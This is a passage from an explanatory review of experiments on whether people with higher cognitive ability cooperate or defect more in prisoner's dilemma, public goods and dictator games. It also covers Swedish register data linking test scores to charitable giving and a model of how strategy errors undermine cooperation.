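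Other researchers dispute the claim about ancestral life. Fehr and Henrich suggested that one-shot encounters may have been common then, and Hagen and Hammerstein replied that anonymous ones could not have been. Experimental choices between two buttons or colours in London are poor evidence for either side. The link between test scores and defection may still be real even if the evolutionary explanation is wrong.

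### The same students in one-shot and ten-round games

In a first session, experimenters at Universitat Jaume I in Castellón, Spain, measured students' ability with a 40-item test of abstract reasoning, then measured their altruism by how much they gave in a dictator game with €10. They split the students into four groups at the median of each measure and invited them back. In the second session, 162 students played only with others from their own group, without knowing that there were groups.

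The students first played ten one-shot games with changing partners, and then three ten-round games, each with a new partner. The ten-round games used the payoffs from the example above, and the one-shot payoffs were ten times as large. Before each choice, the students predicted what their partner would do and what share of players would cooperate, and they earned extra money for good predictions.

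In the first one-shot game, the more altruistic students cooperated more and the better reasoners cooperated less. The table shows how the odds of cooperating changed with each trait, holding constant the other trait, the student's stated expectations and a few other factors. The average high scorer gave about ten more correct answers than the average low scorer.

| | Ten one-shot games | First ten-round game | Second ten-round game | Third ten-round game |
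|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more correct answers | Odds × 0.4 | Odds × 1.8 | Odds × 1.5 (not significant) | No effect |
| €1 more given as dictator | Odds × 1.2 | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Students with higher ability were less inclined to cooperate with a partner they met only once, but the same students were more inclined to cooperate the first time they had a partner for ten rounds. A selfish player who understands both games would behave this way, and a general taste for defection can't explain the difference.

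The experimenters describe ability as counteracting altruism in the one-shot games and reinforcing it in the first ten-round game. The figures support the first claim. Among poor reasoners, the odds of cooperating were about three times as high for altruistic students as for less altruistic ones, while altruistic students who reasoned well were no more cooperative than students low on both traits. The second claim is harder to accept because, in the ten-round games, altruism had no measurable effect for ability to reinforce. When the experimenters compared the four groups instead of individual scores, they found no significant differences in cooperation in any ten-round game.

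By the second and third ten-round games, neither trait predicted cooperation. Students' expectations of their partners did predict it, and those expectations closely followed what the partners had done before. In all four groups, about 40 to 60 per cent of choices were cooperative until the last round, when cooperation fell sharply. The better reasoners did not stop cooperating sooner, as would be expected if they had reasoned further back from the last round. But three games may be too few for such a difference to appear, since people seem to learn when to stop mainly from experience.

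The design makes some of these results hard to interpret. All the students played the one-shot games first, so the good reasoners had already seen cooperation collapse when they began the ten-round games, and their change of behaviour may partly reflect that experience. Students also played only with others of similar reasoning ability, so a low cooperation rate among good reasoners reflects both their own inclinations and the effect of meeting other defectors. The first one-shot choice has neither problem, and it already showed the negative effect of ability.

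### Older players and shorter games

Kawamura and colleagues, at Kansai University near Osaka, recruited 368 residents of the surrounding area instead of students. Participants were 18 to 85 years old, with an average age of 56. Some played games of two or four rounds, and others played indefinitely repeated games with the same expected lengths (δ = 0.5 or 0.75). After the games, everyone answered 16 Raven items. Kawamura and colleagues counted anyone who scored above the median of 8 as a high scorer.

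| Game | Low scorers' cooperation rate | High scorers' cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two rounds | 25.3% | 15.8% |
| Exactly four rounds | 24.9% | 22.6% |
| Random ending, two rounds expected (δ = 0.5) | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Random ending, four rounds expected (δ = 0.75) | 29.2% | 38.0% |

High scorers' cooperation rate more than doubled from the shortest fixed game to the longest random one, while low scorers' rate barely changed. (Kawamura and colleagues write that high scorers cooperated somewhat more at δ = 0.5, but their table shows the reverse.) With age, sex and personality held constant, high scorers' odds of cooperating were 2.5 times as high in the four-round game with a random ending as in the one with a fixed ending. Low scorers' odds were practically the same in both games.

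In the two-round game, the last round is in effect a one-shot game between partners who have already played once. The published averages imply that low scorers cooperated in about 25 per cent of those last rounds and high scorers in about 14 per cent. This agrees with the one-shot results from London and Castellón, although the two-round game's sample had a much wider range of ability.

Mutual cooperation earned each player 75 points and mutual defection 45, while a player who defected on a cooperator got 100 and the partner got 10. By the method used earlier, Grim Trigger earns more on average than Always Defect at δ = 0.5 only if at least about 88 per cent of partners use Grim Trigger. At δ = 0.75, the threshold drops to 35 per cent. High scorers changed their behaviour much as players who understood this would, with their estimated use of Always Defect falling from 75 per cent at δ = 0.5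 to 43 per cent at δ = 0.75. Low scorers' estimated use fell less, from 76 to 61 per cent.

It's less clear that the low scorers lost money by adjusting so little. At δ = 0.75, an estimated 38 per cent of all players cooperated conditionally, 51 per cent always defected and 7 per cent always cooperated. In a rough calculation that ignores players' errors, conditional cooperation and constant defection earn almost the same against that mix of players. The high scorers could therefore have cooperated more because they guessed well about their partners, because they felt a little goodwill, or both.

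Each participant in Osaka played only one of the four games, so the comparison is between different high scorers, not the same people across games. The percentages in the table also do not adjust for age. Reasoning scores usually fall with age, so the low scorers in this sample of people aged 18 to 85 are probably older. According to *Prosocial Behavior Increases with Age across Five Economic Games*, older people also tend to be more generous in such games, so age may explain some of the low scorers' cooperation in the two-round game.

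### Contributions to a common pot

Public goods games extend the prisoner's dilemma to groups. Each member decides how much of their money to put into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally. If four people play and the experimenter doubles the pot, every euro contributed returns fifty cents to each member, so the contributor loses fifty cents and the group gains a euro. Someone who wants only money should contribute nothing in a one-shot game.

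*Intelligence and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments* (Mekvabishvili, 2026) reports two such games, each lasting 20 periods. When everyone started with the same amount of money, people with higher intelligence scores contributed less and expected less of others. When some members were richer than others, this pattern disappeared, and among the richer members, the more intelligent ones kept their contributions steadier over time. People who see that each contribution loses them money should give less in both games, so a better grasp of self-interest alone can't explain the difference. The conference abstract gives no sample or effect sizes, so the result is weak evidence until a full paper is available.

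In public goods games without a known end, ability seems to favour cooperation. Drouvelis and Pearce, in *Leadership under the shadow of the future*, had one player, the leader, contribute before the others and collected complete strategies from everyone. More intelligent leaders were less likely to choose a free-riding strategy. In *Intelligence promotes cooperation in long-term interaction*, more able participants used lenient and forgiving strategies more often when the chance of another round was very high.

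Other experimenters have sorted people both by their inclination to cooperate and by their strategic ability. Contributions stayed high only in groups whose members were both inclined to cooperate and able to recognise what they would gain from lasting cooperation.

### Null and contrary results

Several experiments do not fit the claim that able people defect more when the future doesn't matter. Kanazawa and Fontaine themselves cite a study by Han and colleagues, who found that more intelligent Chinese children behaved no differently from their classmates in public goods, ultimatum and dictator games. Millet and Dewitte found that people who gave more than their share to a public good were more intelligent, though their game was unusual because participants first watched the group narrowly miss its target twice. Burks and colleagues found that high scorers initially cooperated more, but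 the difference was not significant once the analysis accounted for attitudes to risk.

The evidence that ability reduces cooperation is weaker still for finitely repeated games. The gap in Osaka was nearly 10 percentage points in the two-round game and about 2 in the four-round game, where it was not significant. In Castellón, the only significant effect in a ten-round game was positive. Kawamura and colleagues also cite another ten-round experiment in which a person's own score did not predict how often they cooperated.

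Researchers disagree about whether higher ability should make people cooperate more or less when cooperation does not pay. In *Does cognitive performance predict one-shot cooperation in a longitudinal design?*, Acem, Isler and colleagues (2023) registered a plan to test whether people with higher fluid intelligence cooperate more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, reasoning that cooperating takes self-control.

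The negative effect of ability on cooperation has the best support in one-shot games where adults choose at the same time and unseen. The London and Castellón studies both found it there, and the last rounds in Osaka suggest the same. But the London study had 68 participants and a barely significant result, the Castellón study had only two sessions for each of its four groups, and the Osaka comparison does not control for age. The effect probably exists under those conditions, but nobody yet knows how large it is or how far it extends.

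### From defection to selfishness

Even if the effect were firmly established, it would not show that able people are more selfish. People who care equally about others can still choose differently if they expect their partners to act differently. Suppose two students each value a euro for their partner half as much as a euro for themselves. With the one-shot payoffs in Castellón, cooperating with a cooperator costs €8 and gives the partner €20, which these students would find worthwhile. Cooperating with a defector costs €10 and gives the partner €18, which they would not. They should therefore cooperate if they expect more than a third of partners to do so. If one student expects 40 per cent to cooperate and the other expects 20, only the first will cooperate.

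The better reasoners in Castellón expected less cooperation in the one-shot games, and they predicted their partners' choices more accurately in the first four. The altruistic students who reasoned less well expected the most cooperation. Very few students cooperated with someone they expected to defect. Among the more altruistic students, such choices made up only 2.8 per cent of one-shot decisions. Cooperation in these games depended heavily on expecting the partner to cooperate too.

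How much expectations can explain depends on the payoffs. In Kanazawa and Fontaine's game, cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, while cooperating with a defector lowers it by only 1 and raises the partner's by 4. Someone with a steady concern for others would therefore have more reason to cooperate with a partner they expect to defect. Low expectations would lead to defection here only among people who cooperate to reciprocate.

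In Castellón, expectations also did not fully explain the negative effect of ability. The effect in the table remains after controlling for students' stated expectations and for how much they had given as dictators. Both measures are imperfect, so controlling for them removes only part of the influence of what they measure. The remaining effect may also reflect how well the students understood the rules. A student who hasn't fully understood that the partner changes every time may cooperate in the hope that the same partner will reciprocate later, which can't happen.

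Dal Bó and Fréchette observe that cooperation falls to low levels as people gain experience in games where it cannot be an equilibrium, including one-shot games. In Castellón, cooperation fell to zero at some point between the fifth and ninth one-shot games in three of the four groups, including the less altruistic poor reasoners. A few rounds of practice should not have ended cooperation that came from unconditional kindness, so the students in these groups who cooperated at first had either misjudged the game or hoped their partners would cooperate too.

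Kindness cannot explain cooperation with a computer opponent, which gains nothing from it. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told students that they were playing an indefinitely repeated game against a program that used Grim Trigger. Only 3 to 8 per cent of them played as the theory recommends at least 95 per cent of the time. The paper's 2021 version describes players who defected after cooperating, perhaps gambling that the game was about to end. Cognitive differences predicted how close people came to the best play, while a lasting bias towards cooperation was associated with non-cognitive traits.

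*In Search of Homo economicus* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2014) is the most direct attempt to find people who are both able and selfish. Of 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs, 31 kept all the money for themselves in every dictator game and prisoner's dilemma. They had high IQs and made decisions deliberatively. Another 39 were nearly as selfish, giving away at most 15 per cent as dictators and cooperating no more than once (Dolan, 2014, *Scientists go looking for an actual 'Homo economicus' — and find a few*). Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that this second group acted on impulse, so people can make almost the same selfish choices with very different amounts of thought.

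The 31 were also less exceptional than the label *homo economicus* suggests. Discover's *Spotted at last homo economicus* reports that their average IQ was only 107, about 10 points above the others, and that many people in the rest of the sample scored as high. Younger participants were more likely to be in the group, which included 18 per cent of those in their twenties and 5 per cent of those in their forties. Yamagishi and colleagues selected the 31 for being selfish, so their scores show that selfish people can be bright, but not whether bright people are usually selfish.

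Research on economics students raises the same problem of inference. They behave more selfishly than other students in many experiments, but *The games economists play* distinguishes a student who cares less about fairness from one who cares as much but has a different idea of what is fair. In Castellón, where the experimenters measured giving separately, students with higher reasoning scores gave slightly less in the dictator game. The correlation was −0.17, so differences in reasoning account for about 3 per cent of the variation in what students gave.

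## The view that more able people care more about others

Some researchers think that more able people have a stronger wish to help others, which neither skill nor sharper self-interest would give them. In *Hive Mind* (2016), the economist Garett Jones claims that people with higher IQs are "nicer than most other people", at least in settings such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Elinder and Erixson (2023), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, review reasons why more able people might care more about others. Peter Singer suggested that ethical reasoning may be an evolutionary side effect of high intelligence. Herrnstein and Murray argued that more intelligent people understand better what others need. Other theories predict that more able people will be more generous even if they don't care more about others, because they can more easily earn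 back what they give away, and giving may impress others or bring favours in return.

Testing the view therefore requires choices in which the giver gets little or nothing back. Some of Jones's evidence doesn't meet this condition. In one experiment he describes, players paid into a pot that doubled only if it passed a threshold of about €10. High scorers paid in more, but Jones accepts that they may have calculated that their money had a good chance of getting the pot past the threshold.

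### Sending money and returning it

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, tested 1,066 trainee truck drivers at a large American company. The trainees took a Raven test and played a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a simple kind of trust game. Two players start with $5 each. The first mover sends all or none of it, and the second mover then sends back any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $5. The experimenters double whatever either player sends.

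If neither player sends anything, both end with $5. If both send everything, both end with $10. If the first mover sends $5 and the second returns nothing, the second ends with $15 and the first with nothing. Each trainee made choices for both roles. As second mover, they stated separately what they would return if they received money and if they received none. The experimenters then paired the trainees randomly and anonymously.

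About two-thirds of the trainees sent the $5 as first movers, and high scorers did so more often. A trainee with the highest possible score was an estimated 28 percentage points more likely to send the money than one with the lowest, after controlling for schooling, age, race, sex, household income and personality. However, sending was also a good investment. Second movers returned $3.73 on average, which doubled to $7.46, so a selfish first mover who predicted this would have sent the money. High scorers predicted others' choices more accurately in most cases, and they were more willing to take risks. When Burks and colleagues also controlled for attitudes to risk and expected returns, the estimate fell to 21 points and was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

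The second mover's choice is a better test of preferences because it doesn't depend on a guess about the partner. Each dollar returned costs the second mover a dollar and earns nothing, so a selfish player returns nothing, whether they received $5 or nothing. High scorers returned slightly more than others after receiving $5 (a correlation of 0.09), which sharper self-interest can't explain. But they returned less than others after receiving nothing (−0.17), so they weren't simply kinder to everyone.

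High scorers may have cared more about repaying people in kind, or about equal shares. If the first mover sends $5, the second mover has $15 and the first mover has nothing, and returning the full $5 leaves them with $10 each. If the first mover sends nothing, both have $5. Someone who wants equal shares would therefore return the full $5 in the first case and nothing in the second.

Mistakes could also produce this pattern. Suppose everyone wanted to return $5 after a transfer and nothing otherwise, but some people misunderstood the task and chose at random. They would return $2.50 on average in both cases, which is less than they wanted after a transfer and more than they wanted after nothing. Low scorers made more inconsistent choices in the tasks about risk and waiting. Trainees who chose consistently in those tasks also returned more after a $5 transfer and less after nothing, though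 these correlations were all below 0.1. Some of the difference between high and low scorers may therefore reflect understanding rather than motives.

### Swedish military records

A much larger sample comes from Sweden, where nearly all men born between 1951 and 1979 took a cognitive test at 18 or 19 when they enlisted for military service. The test covered logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability, and the men had a reason to try because better scores led to more attractive positions. Elinder and Erixson linked the scores of about 1.27 million men to official records of what they did decades later. Unlike student samples, this one covers almost the whole range of ability.

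The records show whether a man gave at least 200 kronor (about $20) in one gift to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015, whether he voted in the 2009 European Parliament election, and whether his household owned a car that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity. The next table shows how much more likely each behaviour was among men who scored one standard deviation higher (about 15 IQ points). The overall shares are calculated from the published effects.

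| Behaviour | Approximate share of men | Increase among all men | Increase between twin brothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 17% | 41% | 26% |
| Voted | 43% | 30% | 11% |
| Had an eco-friendly car | 12% | 14% | 13% |

These increases are relative, so the 41 per cent increase for charity is a rise of 7.1 percentage points. Men with the highest of the nine possible scores were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest. Scores on the logical and verbal parts predicted all three behaviours best. Among about 3,200 women who had enlisted voluntarily, higher scores also went with more giving and voting, but not clearly with car ownership.

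The last column compares 5,890 pairs of male twins. Twin brothers usually grow up in the same home and go to the same schools, so a difference between them can't come from what they shared. The comparison also holds constant a psychologist's rating of each man's personality at enlistment. A twin who scored one standard deviation higher than his brother was 4.7 percentage points more likely to give and 4.8 points more likely to vote. Without the comparison between brothers, the figures for the same men were 7.6 and 12.9 points. Family background and personality therefore seem to account for well over half of the link with voting but less than half of the link with giving.

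Elinder and Erixson published the final version in *The Economic Journal* in 2025, with slightly different estimates. Petrova (2026) reports in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* that the difference in car ownership between twins was no longer statistically significant. The charity result is the most useful one here, because voting may partly reflect how easily someone follows politics, and a car is useful to its owner.

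### Income, schooling and reputation

Income is an unlikely explanation for differences of this size, although high scorers tend to earn more and giving away 200 kronor is a smaller sacrifice for a rich person than for a poor one. When Elinder and Erixson added income, years of education, marriage and parenthood to the twin comparison, the estimates hardly changed. A large meta-analysis of social class, described in PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis*, also points away from income because the effect it found was slight.

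Schooling is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The 2023 version of the Swedish study gives education only a minor role, but Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) quotes Erixson as saying that education plays an important role and that intelligence also has an independent influence. If able people stay in education longer and learn there to think about strangers' needs, they may really care more, but because of what they learned rather than because they reason well.

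Family background can also lead to both schooling and generosity. *Learning to give* (2026) used polygenic scores to study people and their siblings in the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study. These scores add up many small genetic differences that predict a trait such as educational attainment. Both genes and the shared family environment contributed to the link between education and prosocial behaviour. The Swedish comparison removes the influence of the shared environment but only part of the genetic influence, because non-identical twins differ genetically.

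Reputation is a weaker explanation for charitable donations than for most public acts of generosity, because other people don't know about a donation unless the donor mentions it. Donors could also gain financially, since Sweden's tax system refunded a quarter of a person's gifts if they totalled at least 2,000 kronor a year. If the refund had been the main motive, many donors should have given just enough to qualify. Elinder and Erixson found no clear cluster of donors at 2,000 kronor, but they did find one at 2,400, the yearly total for someone who gives 200 a month.

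The way the register counts gifts may matter more. Donors had to give the charity their personal identity number to qualify for the refund, and able people may be more likely to give in ways that are recorded. The register covers only 47 per cent of the money that approved charities received. The rest includes small and anonymous gifts from individuals, as well as bequests and gifts from organisations. The register also leaves out volunteering and help for neighbours, and Elinder and Erixson accept that less able people may do as much or more of these. The records are good evidence that able men make more registered donations, but weaker evidence that they are more generous overall.

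### Dictator games and surveys

The recipient in a dictator game cannot respond, so giving can't be a strategy for earning more. Reputation and income also matter less when the choice is anonymous and everyone divides the same sum. If more able people generally cared more about others, they should give more in this game.

The results are inconsistent. Elinder and Erixson list nine papers on intelligence and generosity in dictator games and similar experiments. Four found, as in Castellón, that more intelligent people were less generous, three found that they were more generous, and two found no relationship.

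The link between ability and generosity can depend on how ability is measured, even among the same students. Chen, Chiu and colleagues (2013), in *Too smart to be selfish*, compared students' test scores and grades with their choices in two dictator-type tasks, one with small sums and one with larger sums. Students with higher SAT mathematics scores were more generous in both tasks, while students with higher grades were more generous in one and more selfish in the other. Han, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Intelligence and Prosocial Behavior*, had children play four games and found that smarter children were more prosocial in the more complicated tasks but not in the simple ones. If smarter children were more prosocial only because they cared more about others, the difference should have appeared in the simple tasks too.

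Most surveys show a positive link between ability and concern for others. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) uses answers from 80,000 people in 76 countries. To measure altruism, interviewers asked how willing people were to give to good causes and how much of an unexpected €1,000 they would donate. People who rated themselves as better at mathematics reported more altruism, more trust and more willingness to return favours. They also reported more willingness to punish unfair behaviour and take revenge. This resembles the truck drivers' lower returns to people who had sent them nothing. The relationships varied somewhat between countries.

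People who like to present themselves well may claim to be both good at mathematics and generous, and this alone would produce a correlation between the two answers. Falk and colleagues reduced this problem for altruism by choosing questions that had predicted people's choices in experiments with real money. But they measured ability with a single self-rating.

In a smaller Swedish survey, Elinder and Erixson compared 581 men's answers about altruism with their actual test scores from enlistment. Men who scored one standard deviation higher on the test rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations higher on altruism. Because the scores came from a test, people overstating their mathematical ability can't explain this result, but more able men may still know better which answer sounds good. Elinder and Erixson couldn't check the answers against the donation records under the terms the men had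 agreed to.

The most direct evidence about motives also comes from questionnaires. Guo and colleagues studied 518 Chinese undergraduates and found that more intelligent students reported more prosocial behaviour. Tyshko (2020), in *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds*, explains that the researchers attributed this to greater empathy and a stronger moral identity (being a good person mattered more to how the students saw themselves). This is what the view predicts, but students who want to look good could exaggerate their empathy, moral identity and good deeds together.

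In a survey, the website Clearer Thinking found almost no correlation between IQ and the amount people said they had donated (0.01) or the time they said they had volunteered (−0.06), with or without a control for income. Clearer Thinking acknowledges that this contradicts most earlier research.

### How kindness and defection can go together

The Swedish donations and the one-shot defections in London and Castellón could both be true of the same people, even though they seem to conflict. One reason is that the link between kindness and cooperation is weak. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality and behaviour in six economic games, and the average correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. Suppose that altruism correlates with one-shot cooperation at 0.26, the top of that range, and with ability at 0.15, as in the Swedish survey. Ability would then raise cooperation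 through altruism by 0.15 × 0.26, or about 0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability. A slightly better understanding of the game, or slightly lower expectations of the partner, could easily outweigh this effect.

With the one-shot payoffs in Castellón, the kinder of two students can defect while the other cooperates. Suppose one student values a euro for the partner at 50 cents and expects a quarter of partners to cooperate. Cooperating costs this student €9.50 on average and gives the partner €18.50, which the student values at €9.25, so defecting is slightly better. A second student values the partner's euro at 45 cents but expects 70 per cent of partners to cooperate. Cooperating then costs €8.60 on average and gives the partner €19.40, which the student values at €8.73, so cooperating is slightly better.

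The truck drivers' choices suggest that high scorers' kindness may also depend more on how the other person behaves. When both players choose at the same time, neither can see whether the other has been generous. A person who repays generosity but expects none will defect, even though they would have returned money to a partner who sent some first.

The recipients also differ, since a charity helps people who need the money, while a laboratory partner is usually another participant who will be paid anyway. Someone who cares most about need could give to charity every month and still keep €10 rather than give it to a fellow student. The Swedish records and the one-shot experiments cover different people, so they can't show how often the same person does both.

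If the link between ability and kindness is this small, it can't explain much of the difference in cooperation between the high- and low-score sessions at Warwick. When a group is split at its median, the average scores of the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. Given the correlations above, the resulting difference in altruism would raise the high scorers' cooperation rate by only about 3 percentage points, while the gap by the end was at least 40 points. Small differences can grow as players respond to each other, but the two groups started out cooperating at similar rates.

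## Whether mistakes in carrying out a strategy explain the difference

If the gap at Warwick comes mainly from a difference in skill, any of several skills could explain it. A player in a repeated game has to see the benefit of lasting cooperation, guess what the partner will do, and stick to their plan round after round.

If low scorers make more mistakes in carrying out their strategies, cooperation will break down more often in their groups, even if they have the same goals as high scorers and understand the game equally well. In that case, the gap in cooperation would not be evidence about what either group wants.

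### Tit-for-Tat as a machine with two states

A player using Tit-for-Tat is always in one of two states, "cooperate" or "punish", depending on the partner's last choice. In every round after the first, the player must update the state and then choose the matching action, and can make a mistake at either step.

A transition error is a mistake in updating the state. For example, the partner has just cooperated, but the player confuses this round with an earlier one and moves to the "punish" state. The player then defects, believing the strategy requires it. An action error is a mistake in choosing the action, such as pressing the wrong button when the player knows they should cooperate. Someone who uses Always Defect or Always Cooperate can make only action errors, because those strategies have a single state.

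*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) attributes transition errors mainly to limits of working memory, the capacity to hold and update information while using it. It attributes action errors to distraction or lack of care. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test memory or attention separately.

A single mistake can lower both players' payoffs for many rounds. If one of two Tit-for-Tat players defects by mistake, the partner defects in the next round, while the first player returns to cooperating. The two then take turns defecting until another mistake occurs or the supergame ends, and they average 31 points per round instead of 48. Two Grim Trigger players do worse, because after one mistaken defection both usually defect for the rest of the supergame and earn 25 points per round.

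Even low error rates add up over several rounds. Suppose each player wrongly breaks mutual cooperation 5 per cent of the time. The probability that neither player errs in a given round is 0.95². At δ = 0.75, a pair can expect three more rounds, and the probability that cooperation lasts through all three is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. If each player errs 15 per cent of the time, that probability falls to 0.85⁶, or about 38 per cent.

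### The Heidelberg experiment

To study these errors, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos ran a new experiment with 214 people at the University of Heidelberg. The payoffs and the continuation probability of 0.75 were the same as at Warwick. On the first day, participants had 30 minutes to answer 36 Raven items. On the second day, 108 of them played in four high-scoring and four low-scoring sessions, and the other 106 played in eight mixed sessions. Play ended after 45 minutes or 42 supergames, whichever came first.

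The experimenters drew the supergame lengths in advance and used the same lengths in every session. At Warwick, the low-score sessions happened to get longer supergames at the start, and this design removes that difference. As at Warwick, test scores did not predict whether people cooperated in the first round.

In the first 20 supergames, players in the high-score sessions cooperated about 10 percentage points more than those in the mixed sessions and earned 2.5 points more per round. Players in the low-score sessions cooperated 22 percentage points less than those in the mixed sessions and earned 5.6 points less. After the 20th supergame, the high-score and mixed sessions no longer differed significantly, but the low-score sessions remained just as far behind.

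Low scorers therefore gained from mixing and high scorers lost, at least early on. The low scorers gained more than the high scorers lost, so mixing raised average earnings by 1.5 to 2 points per round, and it also raised average cooperation by 6 or 7 percentage points. The sums were small. A loss of 5.6 points per round over a session of 151 rounds comes to about €3.40, compared with average earnings of €23 per participant.

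The gap between the high- and low-score sessions was about 32 percentage points in the first 20 supergames and 28 points afterwards, close to the 26-point average over whole sessions at Warwick. The gap at Warwick widened because low scorers stopped cooperating, whereas in Heidelberg low scorers also learned to cooperate, but more slowly and less fully than high scorers. Always Defect fell from just over 40 per cent of play in Heidelberg's low-score sessions at first to just over 20 per cent by the end.

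The length of the sessions may explain part of this contrast. The first 20 supergames in Heidelberg lasted 71 rounds, nearly as many as the average low-score session at Warwick. With more time, the low scorers at Warwick might also have begun to cooperate, although there was no sign of it when their sessions ended.

### How much of the gap comes directly from mistakes

The computer recorded only what each player chose, so Proto and colleagues had to infer errors from those choices. They compared each player's choices, in blocks of five supergames, with Always Defect, Always Cooperate, Grim Trigger and Tit-for-Tat. For each strategy, they worked out which errors the player must have made for the choices to fit. They then picked the strategy and error rates that made the choices most likely.

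The last column of the results table gives the share of blocks in which Always Defect fitted best, alone or tied with another strategy.

| Players in Heidelberg | Action errors | Transition errors | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers, separated | 2.8% | 1.5% | 6% |
| High scorers, mixed | 3.3% | 1.6% | 8% |
| Low scorers, mixed | 4.2% | 2.0% | 13% |
| Low scorers, separated | 7.1% | 2.7% | 29% |

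Low scorers in separate sessions made more errors of both kinds. A Tit-for-Tat player who made both kinds at these rates would choose wrongly in about 4 per cent of rounds in the high-score sessions and 9 per cent in the low-score ones. Mutual cooperation would then last at least three more rounds about 77 per cent of the time among high scorers and 55 per cent among low scorers.

These rates also allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap mistakes alone can produce. Suppose that everyone uses Tit-for-Tat, and let q be the probability that a player fails to copy the partner's last choice. If each player cooperates with probability x in one round, the probability in the next round is x(1 − q) + (1 − x)q, which moves towards one half over time. At δ = 0.75, this gives an overall cooperation rate of about 88 per cent with the high scorers' error rate and 77 per cent with the low scorers'.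 If everyone used Grim Trigger instead, the cooperation rates would be about 81 and 67 per cent.

Assuming that conditional cooperators erred as often as the average player, mistakes alone would therefore directly produce a gap of 10 to 14 percentage points, between a third and a half of the actual gap of about 30. Most of the rest comes from the choice of strategy, since far more low scorers than high scorers always defected. Mistakes could also have contributed to that choice by making cooperation less rewarding.

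### Why frequent mistakes favour harsher strategies

Proto and colleagues built a model of how this could happen. In the model, players keep moving towards whichever strategy earns the most against the current mix of strategies in their group. The group can end up at Always Defect, Grim Trigger or Tit-for-Tat, depending on the mix it starts with. A strategy's basin of attraction is the range of starting mixes that lead to it. If the starting mix is random, a strategy with a larger basin is more likely to take over.

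As errors become more common, the basin of Always Defect grows, and Grim Trigger's basin expands into Tit-for-Tat's. Proto and colleagues describe this as a shift towards harsher strategies. From harshest to mildest, the strategies are Always Defect, Grim Trigger, Tit-for-Tat and Always Cooperate. With these payoffs, Always Defect is the only equilibrium left when half of all transitions are wrong.

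Errors lower the payoff from Tit-for-Tat in two ways. They disrupt some of the mutual cooperation between Tit-for-Tat players, so these players gain less from meeting each other. They also increase the losses from meeting a constant defector. A Tit-for-Tat player should be exploited only in the first round, but one who mistakenly cooperates again in a later round earns 12 points instead of 25.

The next table shows the size of these effects when everyone makes both kinds of error at the average rates for the first 20 supergames in Heidelberg. The middle column gives the share of partners who must use Tit-for-Tat for it to earn as much as Always Defect. The last column shows how much more Tit-for-Tat earns per round if 60 per cent of partners use it and the rest always defect. These figures are calculated from the payoffs and the published error rates, and Proto and colleagues do not report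 them.

| Error rates | Share of Tit-for-Tat partners needed | Advantage of Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 16% | 9 points |
| High-score sessions | 24% | 5 points |
| Low-score sessions | 32% | 3 points |

At the low scorers' error rates, cooperating still earns more than defecting if about 60 per cent of partners are willing to cooperate, roughly the share when the low-score sessions began. But the advantage is only a third of what it would be without errors. A player who meets a new partner every few rounds could easily miss a difference of 3 points per round. This fits the results from Heidelberg, where the low scorers learned to cooperate, but slowly.

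Always Defect was also most common where errors were most common, as the model mainly predicts. This is weak support because the sessions with more errors also had less able players, and anything else about lower ability that led people to defect would produce the same pattern. Proto and colleagues also estimated errors and strategies from the same choices, so a player whose choices fit none of the four strategies well could affect both estimates.

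After a partner defected, high scorers in the mixed sessions were less likely to cooperate in the next round than high scorers who played among themselves. Low scorers responded to defections much the same way in both settings. The players did not know how the experimenters had formed the groups, so the high scorers must have been reacting to what their partners did. People of similar ability were less lenient when their partners were more erratic, so a measure of how forgiving they are would depend on whom they had been playing with.

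### When the mistake is not the partner's fault

Experiments in which players cannot fully trust what they see have the opposite result. Proto and colleagues cite work by Aoyagi and colleagues, in which players received unreliable information about the partner's choice, and by Fudenberg and colleagues, in which the experimenters sometimes changed a player's choice at random. In both cases, players became more lenient, meaning more willing to overlook a single defection.

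These players were probably lenient because they knew that some defections were accidents. Proto and colleagues suggest that punishment seems pointless when the partner could not have prevented the mistake, but may make a careless partner more careful. A lenient player also avoids starting a long round of retaliation over an accident.

Each player gets the same points whether the experimenters turn a player's cooperation into defection or the player presses the wrong button. Because errors matter in the model only through their effect on payoffs, it cannot explain why people become more lenient in response to the first kind of error and harsher in response to the second. People's beliefs about the cause of a defection seem to matter as well. Proto and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of the two kinds of error to future research.

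### People who choose consistently

Test scores are an indirect measure of how reliably someone follows a plan. To measure this more directly, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues grouped 256 people at the University of Nottingham by how consistent their choices were in a separate task. They registered the main comparison in advance.

In that task, participants divided points between two accounts 25 times, at a different exchange rate each time. The computer would pay out only one account, and each was equally likely. In one round, for example, the options might range from 100 points in account X to 200 in account Y, so each point added to X takes two away from Y. Putting 80 in X and 40 in Y is a poor choice, because 40 in X and 120 in Y was also available. Both options give an even chance of 40 points, but the second gives 120 instead of 80 otherwise, so nobody who prefers more money has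 a reason to choose the first, however they feel about risk.

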